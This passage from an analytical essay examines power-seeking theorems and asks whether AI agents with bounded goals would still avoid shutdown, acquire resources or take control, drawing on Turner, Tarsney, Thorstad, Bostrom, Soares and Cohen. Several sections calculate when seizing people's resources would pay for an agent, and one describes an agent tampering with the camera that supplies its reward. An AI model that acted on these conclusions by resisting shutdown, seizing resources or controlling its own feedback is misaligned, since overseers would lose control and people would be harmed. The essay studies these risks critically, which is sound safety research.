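The hall has more power, but an agent that gets all its reward from being off will still shut down. The theorems are about what holds for most reward functions, and the proof works by swapping rewards. Take any reward function that makes shutting down the only optimal choice. OFF must have a higher reward than the hall, because otherwise the agent could do at least as well by waiting in the hall forever. Now swap the two rewards. Waiting in the hall is now worth what shutting down was worth before, and shutting down is worth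 less, so going to the hall is the better choice. Every reward function that makes shutting down the only optimal choice therefore has a partner that makes going to the hall the better one. The reverse isn't true, because if only room A has a reward, the agent goes to the hall both before and after the swap.

In this argument, "most" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to rearrange its numbers among the states favour the hall as favour OFF. This count doesn't measure how likely a developer is to produce each rearrangement.

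### Which results need patience

The swapping argument didn't depend on the discount factor. Turner and colleagues prove two similar results that hold for every γ from 0 to 1: a state with more options tends to have more power, and an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. But these results require the options after one action to include an exact copy of the options after the other, with the same timing. In the five-state world, waiting in the hall provides the copy. Turner and colleagues concede that real environments will rarely be so symmetrical.

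Removing the option to wait shows why that requirement matters. The agent must now spend exactly one period in the hall before entering A or B, even if the reward there is poor. Suppose the rewards for OFF, the hall, A and B are 0, 16, 19 and 20 in some order. The table gives the number of the 24 possible orders in which the agent does better by going to the hall.

| Discount factor | Agent can wait in the hall | Agent cannot wait in the hall |
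|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| 0.9 | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| 0.99 | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

If the agent can wait in the hall, it goes there at least half the time. If it can't, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 shuts down more often than not, even though the hall leads to two rooms and OFF leads nowhere. One of the 24 orders shows why patience changes the result. Suppose OFF is worth 19, the hall 0 and room A 20. The agent can get 19 every period, or get nothing for one period and 20 every period after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second plan is equivalent to a steady 18, so the agent shuts down. With 0.99, it is equivalent to 19.8, so the agent goes through the hall.

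Turner and colleagues have more general results for γ = 1, where only the agent's long-run average reward counts. Only where the agent ends up matters, so the options don't have to match in their timing. Optimal policies tend to lead towards the larger set of places where the agent could stay. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leaves the player on one "game over" screen forever, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, a fully patient player avoids dying.

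These γ = 1 results extend only partly to agents that are very but not perfectly patient. Power changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left for future work whether such actions also tend to be optimal. How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the rewards. If OFF were worth 19.9 instead of 19 in the example above, the agent would need a discount factor above 0.995 to choose the hall.

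An agent can prefer having options without a long horizon, but a long horizon makes the preference appear in far more situations. This is because, as in the investment example, getting into a better position often means accepting a worse result for a while, and a patient agent is more willing to do that. Patience hardly matters when there is nothing to give up. For example, when only one of the four states has any reward, the agent goes to the hall in three cases out of four at any discount factor above 0.

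The optimal action can also be the one that leads to less power, both for very impatient agents and for fully patient ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which one route leads to more power at every discount factor above 0. But for an agent with a discount factor of 0.12, and with rewards that tend to be high, the other route is optimal about 91% of the time. In another example, from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. When the agent is fully patient (γ = 1), the action leading to less power is optimal for two thirds of randomly chosen reward functions, because the state with more power is usually a detour.

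### What patient agents have to gain

The thesis also examines which actions bring the most power at different discount factors (γ). Turner suggests that greedy agents might tend to accumulate short-term power and patient agents long-term power. At γ = 0, if actions have deterministic results, the agent has the most power in the state from which it can reach the most states in one step. At γ = 1, contrary to what the horizon explanation would suggest, no action can be expected to increase the agent's power, so if it can stay where it is, staying put gives it at least as much power as any other action.

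The definition of power explains this result, which would be odd if power were a stock of resources that patient agents build up. A perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting, so if it could earn a fortune next year, everything the fortune would allow is already within its reach today. It can lose power by closing off options, but it can't gain any. An agent that discounts the future gains power by moving closer to what it might want.

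Turner and colleagues prove a related bound for less extreme cases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is its discount factor. The move can change its power by up to 0.5 if γ is 0.5, but by at most 0.01 if γ is 0.99. A patient agent therefore has little to gain, in this sense of power, from picking up something now that it could just as easily pick up next period. It has much more reason to avoid losses it can't reverse, such as being shut down.

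Patience might still lead to accumulation if opportunities can disappear. When a rival may take the land, or the owner may switch the agent off before it has earned its fortune, a patient agent has reason to act early. But that reason depends on the rivals and the owner, which the theorems don't model. Turner and colleagues treat it as a conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and this gap is one reason to do the same. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

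The results so far cover only optimal policies, which real AI systems rarely find. Turner extends them to a wide range of other decision procedures, provided that someone could redirect those procedures towards different outcomes by changing their settings. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

### Power-seeking with bounded rewards

None of these results requires an unbounded goal. With finitely many states, every reward function has a maximum, and discounting limits the total reward. If an agent can receive at most 1 per period and has a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Tarsney's result about positions that widen an agent's possibilities in every direction also holds for bounded utilities.

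A bounded goal may still limit how much an agent acquires. The theorems assume only that utility has a ceiling, not that the goal can be fully satisfied. In the five-state world, an agent whose only reward is in room A goes through the hall, enters the room and stays there, and it has no use for a second room. The theorems show that agents with such modest goals would still tend to avoid being switched off early. They can't show whether an agent would go on gathering resources without end, because nothing can accumulate in a finite world with fixed options.

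### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity, and objects that the theorems don't address this. An agent already trying to take over would resist being switched off, which helps explain why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would try to take over in the first place. Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap and finds both inadequate.

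One argument is that agents that want to keep their options open will take as many resources as they can, partly so that people can't use those resources against them. But getting rid of people might also remove options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. The other argument is that agents with more options have more power, and that power is dangerous. Thorstad replies that "power" in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense when it charters a boat.

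Thorstad also argues that a designer could use the theorems to people's advantage. The designer would replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, and the agent cares about exactly one of the thirteen states in Dreamland, the hall and the two rooms, then ten of the thirteen possibilities send it to Dreamland. The argument that the agent would avoid shutdown now implies that it will tend to enter Dreamland. Either this works and the danger is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another and treat all ten states as a single outcome. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer but points out that it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states.

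This is a serious objection to inferring probabilities from the theorems, because the number of states in a situation depends partly on how someone chooses to draw the diagram. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. Swapping the values this person gives to the two outcomes would produce a robber. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most rearrangements of the person's values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on which values their upbringing was likely to produce, just as an AI system's behaviour depends on which values its training was likely to produce.

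Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they think it may be hard to find one that avoids bad incentives. The theorems are therefore most informative when we know nothing about an agent's goals, and we should rely less on the counting as we learn more about how training shapes those goals.

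Tarsney's result doesn't depend on counting states, so it avoids the Dreamland problem. But real choices seldom expand an agent's possibilities without also removing some. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

The proof uses a pair of options that give an agent different kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12. An "easy to please" agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and all the others a utility of 1. It prefers the first option because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees it a utility of 1, while the second option gives it an expected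 utility of about 0.92. A "hard to please" agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0. It prefers the second option, which raises its expected utility from 0.11 to 0.25 by giving it a better chance at its favourite outcome. Neither option is therefore more powerful for agents in general, and an agent's patience does not determine which one it prefers.

These differences matter less as an agent gets close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. The easy-to-please agent would use absolute power to rule out its worst outcome, and the hard-to-please agent would use it to secure its best. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So if AI systems have a good chance of reaching such a position, the prediction that they will seek power holds fairly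 well even when we are unsure what they want. The prediction is much weaker if they live among many rivals of similar strength, as people do, because no one can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

Even absolute power has limited appeal for some agents. Tarsney makes an exception for those whose prospects are already very good without it and those who would lose a lot by seeking it. The easy-to-please agent expects a utility of 0.92 from the second option, so absolute power could add at most 0.08, and any attempt with more than an 8% chance of leaving it with nothing would lower its expected utility. Absolute power that takes a year to acquire is also worth nothing to an agent that cares only about the next hour.

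## The reply from certainty: why an agent with an attainable goal may keep acquiring

The argument that a satiable goal ends accumulation assumes that the agent can tell when it has succeeded. The reply from certainty is that an agent with an attainable goal still gains from resources that raise its probability of success. Someone who is 99.9% sure they locked the front door can still go back and try the handle, and an agent that is 99.9% sure it has fulfilled its goal can still use resources to reduce the remaining 0.1% of doubt. If this reply is right, a modest goal doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to stop acquiring resources.

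### A million paperclips and a full cauldron

Bostrom's version, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, begins with an AI whose final goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The AI builds a factory and makes a million, then keeps making more in case it has not actually met the goal. It knows about its paperclips only through its sensors and memory, which could be wrong, and a careful reasoner never gives a probability of exactly 1 to something it learned that way.

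If the AI is asked for exactly one million paperclips, so that any extras would count as failure, it stops making paperclips but keeps working. It counts and recounts them, inspects each one for defects, and builds more and more computing hardware to search for some mistake it hasn't thought of. Bostrom then tries a wider target, anywhere from 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips. This is easier to hit, but the AI still can't be completely sure it has succeeded, so it still has something to check. The number of paperclips makes no difference either. *Superintelligence 12*, a page from an online reading group on the book, describes the same problem for an AI that wants only ten.

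Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the argument to explain why the broomstick in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" floods the workshop. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with no extra credit for each bucket. It keeps adding water because it looks for actions with high expected utility, and there is always a chance that the cauldron has a leak or that "full" means slightly above the brim. If it is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare, it will use them to become a little surer. Soares concludes that maximising expected utility turns a bounded goal into an open-ended one.

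The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a single insatiable desire would be enough to make an agent keep acquiring resources. It adds that a single goal the agent is never certain it has achieved would have the same effect, even if that goal is as simple as painting a particular car red.

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent is never completely certain that it has succeeded.
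2. More resources would always reduce its remaining doubt.
3. Nothing the agent cares about counts against acquiring them.
4. So the agent always prefers to acquire more.

It is reasonable to assume that an agent with a goal in the physical world will always have some doubt about whether it has succeeded. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can remove that doubt, but designers couldn't rely on it. The standard 64-bit format rounds a probability within about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> of 1 to exactly 1, so an agent that stored its probability of success this way would see no benefit in a further check. An agent that stored its probability of failure instead could still distinguish far smaller numbers.

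The premise that resources always reduce doubt is less clear. Part of the case for it is a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which Tarsney uses to argue that agents generally have reason to gather information. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility. That is weaker than the premise, because the information may not raise expected utility either. An archer who has already shot their only arrow, for example, gains nothing from a better view of the target. A recount is useful to the paperclip AI only because the AI could act on the result, by making the missing paperclips or destroying the surplus.

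Extra resources also reduce some doubts more than others. If the AI has miscounted, a second count will probably reveal the mistake. If it has hallucinated the whole million, it may hallucinate the recount as well, and running the same faulty program on ten times as many computers would not help much. A separately designed machine with its own cameras would be a better check. At some point the AI may run out of checks that it can expect to work. Bostrom answers that it could still expand its hardware to search for new ones, with some chance of finding one. So the premise probably holds for a very capable agent, but only in the sense that another unit of resources is worth slightly more than nothing. Whether the agent acquires that unit then depends on what it would have to give up.

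### How much certainty is worth buying

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With invented figures, let it start with a 1% chance of failure, and let R units of resources reduce that chance to 0.01e<sup>−R/10</sup>. Every ten units then remove about 63% of whatever doubt remains. Each unit also costs the agent c, measured on the same scale as success, so a price of 10<sup>−6</sup> means that the agent would accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of failure to avoid acquiring one unit. Its expected utility is

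$$1 - 0.01\,e^{-R/10} - cR.$$

When the agent has R units, one more lowers its chance of failure by about 0.001e<sup>−R/10</sup>. It is worth acquiring as long as this is more than c, so the agent stops at

$$R = 10 \ln\!\left(\frac{0.001}{c}\right).$$

If c is 0.001 or more, even the first unit isn't worth having.

An agent with an unbounded goal behaves differently. Suppose that its utility rises by 0.001 for every unit it acquires, the same gain the bounded agent gets from its first unit, and that it gives up as much for each unit as the bounded agent does.

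| Price of a unit, c | Bounded agent stops at | Chance of failure it leaves | Unbounded agent stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 units | 1 in 100 | 0 units |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | About 69 units | 1 in 100,000 | Never |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | About 207 units | 1 in 100 billion | Never |
| 0 | Never | Falls towards 0 | Never |

At any price between 0 and 0.001, the bounded agent eventually stops acquiring resources, while the unbounded agent continues. Cutting the price by a factor of a million only triples the amount the bounded agent acquires. Both agents go on forever only when resources are free, and even then the bounded agent would never give up more than 0.01 of utility for all the resources in the universe.

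Boundedness therefore reduces the incentive to acquire resources without removing it, and whether the remaining incentive has any effect depends on what the agent must give up to acquire them. Soares is right that maximising expected utility can make a bounded goal open-ended, but in this model that happens only when the agent gives up nothing. The broomstick in the example gives up nothing by using the "extra resources lying around", which leaves open whether it would take someone else's well.

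How much the bounded agent acquires before it stops depends heavily on how quickly resources reduce doubt. The model assumes they reduce it exponentially. If the chance of failure were 0.01/(1 + R) instead, the first few units would help more, but further units would stay useful for much longer. At a price of 10<sup>−6</sup>, the agent would stop at 99 units, not very different from before. At a price of 10<sup>−12</sup>, it would stop at 99,999 units instead of 207. We have no good reason to expect one of these curves over the other for a real task, so the model doesn't show that a bounded agent would acquire little in absolute terms.

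The agent might also give up less for each unit as it acquires more, as it would with Bostrom's self-copying space probes. Bostrom argues that an agent that cared about only one small region could then keep expanding indefinitely to protect it, even with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose that in the exponential model, the amount it gives up per unit starts at 10<sup>−6</sup> and falls at the same rate as the benefit. The benefit of each unit is then always a thousand times what the agent gives up for it. The agent never stops acquiring, and gives up only 0.00001 in total over the endless series. Having to give something up for each unit therefore stops the agent only if the amount doesn't fall too fast.

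A bounded agent might also contain an unbounded one. Soares warns that a system with a modest overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximise something else, such as memory efficiency. If one of these became a resourceful optimiser, it would behave as the last column of the table describes, and the system's overall goal might do little to restrain it.

### What the agent would have to give up

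People usually stop short of certainty because pursuing it would interfere with their other aims. A traveller who has already checked the stove would miss the train by checking it again. Soares makes a similar point with a partial list of what Mickey Mouse wants besides a full cauldron. A flooded workshop has a utility of −10, someone's death −1,000,000, and a funny result 0.2. When the cauldron is already 99.9% likely to be full, another bucket can add at most 0.001. Ignoring the value of a funny result, Mickey should refuse that bucket if the risk of a flood is more than 1 in 10,000 or the risk of killing someone is more than 1 in a billion. The broomstick pours it because Mickey's instructions mentioned only the cauldron.

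Other aims can have this effect even if they are weak. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failure can gain at most a millionth of the value of success by removing that chance. If it cares about people's farmland even two millionths as much as it cares about its goal, it will not destroy the farmland to become surer. A little goodwill could therefore protect people from an agent that has almost certainly finished its work, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that it would not protect them from an agent with a much better use for their resources.

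Thorstad uses the term "catastrophic underweighting" for an agent that puts much less disvalue on human disempowerment than it should. The reply from certainty needs a stronger assumption. An AI that cared about people a thousandth as much as it should would be badly misaligned, but it might still care far too much to disempower them for a millionth of its goal. For an agent that is nearly certain of success to cause a catastrophe, its concern for people must be almost exactly zero, or what it cares about must not really be their welfare. Training could produce either, so this is only limited reassurance. It offers none while success is still in serious doubt, because the agent then has much more to gain.

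The same arithmetic makes an agent's attitude to resources in themselves important. Tarsney points out that an agent might be averse to seeking power, apart from any effect on its other goals. But if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely. A slight aversion would give the bounded agent a reason to stop, while a slight attraction would leave it with no stopping point. Forethought's conjecture about training is a reason to worry more about the attraction, which could easily influence an AI more than its small remaining doubt about the paperclips.

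Opportunity costs are a weaker restraint on an agent with only one goal, because it doesn't have to weigh more certainty about that goal against other projects. A person who spends an hour checking gives up an hour of something else, but the paperclip AI has no other use for the hour, except perhaps a better check. It would choose carefully between a second count and a new camera, but that is a choice about which resources to acquire first.

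Acquiring resources can also endanger the goal itself, because people may resist. Let f be the agent's chance of failure if it leaves people alone, and let q be the chance that people defeat it if it tries to take their resources. Let s be the chance that its goal succeeds even if they do. To make the attempt as attractive as possible, assume that winning would remove all doubt. The attempt is then worthwhile if

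$$(1-q) + qs > 1 - f, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q(1-s) < f.$$

If defeat would mean certain failure, s is 0, and the agent should attack only if its chance of losing is smaller than its present chance of failure. An AI with a one-in-a-million doubt about its cauldron would have to be more than 99.9999% sure of winning. For most agents in most situations, the risk of defeat is a far stronger reason to leave people alone than the energy an attack would take.

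The protection disappears if people can't undo what the agent has done. Suppose the paperclip AI wants only to have made a million paperclips at some point, and it almost certainly has. Destroying the AI would not change that, so s is as high as the agent's present chance of success, and the inequality holds for any q below 1. The AI has very little to gain from taking more resources, but nothing to lose by trying. People could undo the broomstick's work, however, by emptying the cauldron. A goal that has to stay fulfilled therefore gives people more leverage over the agent, but also gives the agent more to guard.

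People may also add to the agent's doubt. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI might see people as a threat even if they did not want to compete with it, because they could build a rival superintelligence that did. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people will interfere with the agent's work if it leaves them alone. Then f is at least 0.05, and an attack that would end that risk could be worthwhile even with almost a 5% chance of defeat. The danger of resistance restrains an agent only if it can expect to do well living alongside people.

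### When the price becomes negligible

Greater capability reduces some of these burdens. An agent with plenty of computers can run another check without interrupting anything. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter and better-resourced mind can do much more in the world with the same effort. People who say they have no vast ambitions might still accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. An agent that declines to take over the world because it would take too much effort may decide to do it once it becomes easy.

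Resistance is also less likely to succeed against a more capable agent. Redwood Research accepts that this limits its own proposal to satisfy AI preferences that require few resources. It thinks systems with unintended motivations of this kind would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

Yet a more capable agent should also be better at its task, and so have less doubt to remove. If an AI can make paperclips with only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, it needs to be at least that confident of defeating everyone who might object before taking their resources is worth the risk. Greater capability lowers both chances in the inequality, which doesn't settle which is larger. Bostrom's conclusion follows most clearly for an agent with a decisive advantage over everyone else, because it could make its chance of defeat as small as it liked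 by preparing for longer. It would also need to have no aims that conflict with taking everything, not even a small concern for the people in the way. A single-minded superintelligence without rivals fits this description, but an AI system that depends on people for electricity and repairs doesn't, nor does one that shares the world with others of similar strength.

So the reply from certainty shows that a satiable goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. It gives much less support to the claim that agents with such goals will usually behave like agents with unbounded ones. That claim requires acquiring resources to have almost no downside that matters to the agent. Whether this is true depends on the agent's situation and its other preferences, which the goal doesn't determine.

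### Stopping when success is likely enough

Another response is to make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any option above a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. The agent would then no longer pursue the last fraction of a per cent. A contributor to the discussion on *Superintelligence 12* recommends designing minds this way and credits the economist Herbert Simon with observing that people already do this, finding an answer that is good enough and moving on to the next problem.

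Whether an AI keeps checking its work depends on what its threshold applies to. The target of 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips makes many outcomes equally good, but an AI that maximises its chance of hitting the target will keep checking. A threshold on expected utility can be met without near-certainty. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and needs an expected utility of 9. It meets that threshold once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, since 90% of ten is nine. A maximiser with a bounded utility function would keep counting them obsessively.

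In the exponential model, an agent that has to be 99% sure of success needs no extra resources, because it starts with a 1% chance of failure. One that has to be 99.9% sure needs about 23 units. These amounts don't depend on the price, so a satisficer can stop even when resources are free, while a maximiser could not. This behaviour is close to what Soares thinks people want when they ask for a full cauldron, which is for the agent to be resourceful within limits and "not try too hard". MIRI's researchers study this idea as "mild optimization".

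Armstrong returned to satisficers in 2015, objecting that their behaviour is undefined. The rule determines which plans are good enough but not which of them the agent will choose. Armstrong imagines a satisficer that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can press a button to make one paperclip, which more than meets that threshold. It could just press the button, or it could arrange for the universe to be turned into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans are good enough, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the first.

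Bostrom raises the same problem for an AI that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. People would probably think first of building a factory, but the AI might start with the plan that makes success as likely as possible, using all the hardware needed to do so. That plan has more than a 95% chance of success, so the AI would accept it.

A satisficer can choose extreme plans, but unlike a maximiser with free resources, it has no reason to favour them. How much safer this makes it depends on how it searches for plans. Suppose it picks at random from a thousand acceptable plans, three of which involve seizing a country's power grid. It would choose one of those three 0.3% of the time, but over 500 such tasks, the chance of doing so at least once is about 78%. If a satisficer with the same threshold instead started with plans that a cautious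 engineer would suggest, it might never reach one that involves seizing the grid.

Turner thinks the problem is broader, and says the power-seeking theorems extend to several decision procedures, including satisficing. If most acceptable plans pass through powerful positions, a satisficer that picks a plan at random will tend to end up in a powerful position. This argument depends on counting plans, so it is open to Thorstad's Dreamland objection.

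A designer could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. In the model, an agent that had to be 99.9% sure would then stop at 23 units. This rule adds a penalty for using resources, which a maximiser with free resources didn't face, but the designer again has the difficulty of making the penalty cover everything. Armstrong argues that a safe satisficer has to count extreme plans as worse than modest ones, not merely fail to prefer them. It also has to recognise an extreme plan when someone else would carry it out. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the least demanding plan for a lazy AI might be to build a harder-working one to do the job. If the designer's measure counted only the resources that the first AI used itself, this plan could look like the most modest one.

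## Bounded goals that must be kept satisfied over time

A threshold limits how sure of success an agent has to be. A designer could also limit the period in which success counts. Small differences in the goal's wording then determine whether the agent has anything left to gain once it seems to have succeeded.

### Milk with and without a deadline

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to hoard resources or invent new technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

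This is right about the trip to the shop, at least for projects that take longer than they save. But once the milk appears to be in your fridge, nobody is waiting for it. Sia might have imagined the delivery, in which case the milk still needs to be delivered, the sooner the better. Suppose a delivery loses 1% of its value every minute, and Sia sees a one-in-a-million chance that it never happened. A check that would correct a failure by the thirtieth minute is worth about 0.7 millionths of an instant delivery. A project that took a whole day to do the same would be worth less than a millionth of a millionth. Urgency makes slow verification almost worthless, but its value stays above zero, so an agent that gives up nothing by continuing would still continue.

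If Sia's goal is to deliver milk within ten minutes, verification has an end. After ten minutes, Sia has either succeeded or failed, and checking again can't change the outcome.

A deadline does not restrain the agent in the time leading up to it. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, the enchanted broomstick has until 1pm to fill the cauldron, and it still does slightly better with every extra bucket it pours before then. A deadline also does not make the agent harmless afterwards. Arbital points out that the broomstick could go on to destroy the world after 1pm. Its goal would give it no reason either to do so or to refrain, just as the contented paperclip agent was indifferent about its mountain of iron ore.

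Sia could also doubt the clock. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the clock is fast and an independent one-in-a-million chance that the milk never arrived, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that Sia still has something to do. That chance shrinks as the hours pass, because a clock is less likely to be wrong by a day than by a minute. Defining the deadline by the clock's reading would remove the doubt, but it would give an agent running late a reason to stop the clock.

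### Ten million paperclips every year

Suppose an agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Each year's count is final when the year ends, so the agent has no reason to recheck old batches. But unlike the milk-fetcher, it can still miss its target in later years.

Suppose the agent has finished this year's batch, has a one-in-a-billion doubt about the count, and has 100 years of production ahead. Taking over the Earth's resources for a recount would gain it at most a billionth of one year's success. If the attempt had even a one-in-a-million chance of ending production for good, because people fought back or something unforeseen went wrong, the expected loss would be a ten-thousandth of a year's success, 100,000 times the gain. Even if the new machinery removed the same doubt in every later year, the total gain would still be about a thousand times smaller than the expected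 loss.

Gallow warns against assuming that acquiring resources has little downside for a superintelligence, because that depends on its desires, which we may know nothing about. But if it has a yearly paperclip target, we know it would count any risk to next year's production as a downside.

This restraint weakens as the agent nears its final year. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents that can earn rewards only while their budget stays above zero. They must weigh safer policies, which help them survive, against short-term gains that exploit their limited liability (they can't lose more than they have). In the last round, survival has no further value to such an agent. Similarly, a paperclip maker in its final year has no later batch to protect.

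The restraint also depends on seizure being risky. An agent that could take the resources without risk would do so for any gain, however small. Besides a better recount, it could gain protection against events that stop production, such as a factory fire or a government shutdown. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that production ends for good, that seizing resources would cut this to 0.01%, and that a failed attempt would end production at once. An agent that counts every successful year equally would then accept the following risks of failure.

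| Years ahead | Expected successful years if it leaves people alone | Expected successful years after a successful seizure | Highest risk of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 952 | 34% |

So the case for restraint fails when seizure is safe, and for a patient agent it can fail even when seizure isn't very safe. A long future makes defeat worse, but it also makes better protection more valuable. A yearly target could plausibly restrain an agent of modest power, but is much less likely to restrain the nearly all-powerful agents for which Tarsney thinks predictions of power-seeking are most reliable.

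### Survival over ten years and over a thousand

The paperclip maker's goal grows with its horizon, since more years mean more batches. A cleaner test compares a keeper who must preserve one painting for ten years with a keeper who must preserve it for a thousand. Both value success at 1 and failure at 0, and neither has any use for a second painting.

If the yearly chance of losing the painting is h, its chance of surviving T years is

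$$(1-h)^T.$$

With a 0.1% yearly chance of loss, the painting has a 99% chance of lasting ten years and about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. If better locks and a fireproof room cut the yearly chance of loss to 0.01%, the ten-year keeper's chance of success rises to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The thousand-year keeper's rises to about 90%, a gain of about 54 points. The thousand-year keeper gains about 60 times as much from the same protection, though its goal is no larger.

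A long horizon can therefore give an agent a strong reason to gather resources even if its goal is bounded. But the reason weakens as the protection improves.

| Cut in the yearly chance of loss | Points gained over ten years | Points gained over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.9 | 54 |
| From 0.01% to 0.001% | 0.09 | 8.5 |
| From 0.001% to 0.0001% | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| From 0.0001% to 0.00001% | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

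Suppose each tenfold cut in the risk of failure takes one more layer of protection, and a keeper adds a layer only if it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. The ten-year keeper stops after one layer and the thousand-year keeper after three, so a horizon a hundred times as long adds two layers. In practice, later layers may be much harder to build than the first, but that would make both keepers stop sooner.

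These figures use fixed horizons, but the result is similar for agents that discount the future. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent, treats a constant chance of surviving each period as a discount factor. A 0.1% yearly risk of loss reduces the weight of later years just as a discount factor of 0.999 would. The difference is that the agent can lower the risk by buying locks, much as a household saves against a bad year (economists call this precautionary saving).

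An impatient agent has little reason to reduce a risk that is already small. Suppose a keeper gets a fixed benefit from every year in which a painting is intact, and can cut the yearly risk of losing it from 0.1% to 0.01%. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the cut raises the total value of those years by 0.9%. With a discount factor of 0.999, it raises the total by 82%.

### Defence without end

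In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to defend even one thing until the end of time would prefer to use the universe's resources to gather matter and build defences, in case distant aliens arrived millions of years from now. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could likewise keep building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

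The survival formula partly supports them. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. At one in a million a year, the painting has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten million. To have a real chance of preserving it forever, the keeper has to keep reducing the risk. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the painting would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever. No fixed level of protection is enough for this keeper, whereas the thousand-year keeper could stop at three layers.

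Better protection may not require more matter, however, because the keeper might learn to use the same materials more effectively. And if physics guarantees that every painting eventually decays, a keeper that cares only about preserving the painting forever cannot succeed, so it has no reason to gather anything. A keeper that wants the painting to last as long as possible would still have a reason to gather resources. But although its goal concerns one small object, that goal is unbounded in time, because every further year counts for something, just as every further paperclip does for a paperclip maker.

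An agent whose reward has a ceiling at every moment can end up in a similar position. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that must learn from observation what determines its reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, illustrates the argument for general readers with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, which the agent sees through a camera. By holding a piece of paper between the box and the camera, the agent can discover that its reward depends on what the camera sees, whatever the box displays. It then tries to make the camera see a 1 forever, and more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will interfere.

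According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news article about the work, such an agent would "absolutely" use an extraordinary amount of energy to protect its sensors from a remote chance of a comet strike. Whether it would do so depends on how far ahead it cares. If a comet has a one-in-100-million chance of hitting the camera each year, the chance of a hit is one in ten million within ten years, but a hit is almost certain within a billion years. The conclusion that no energy would be left for people also assumes that the agent could gain that much power and would beat people in direct competition.

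Cohen and colleagues therefore discuss myopia as one remedy, although they have concerns about it. The article in The Conversation suggests that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

### What rivals add

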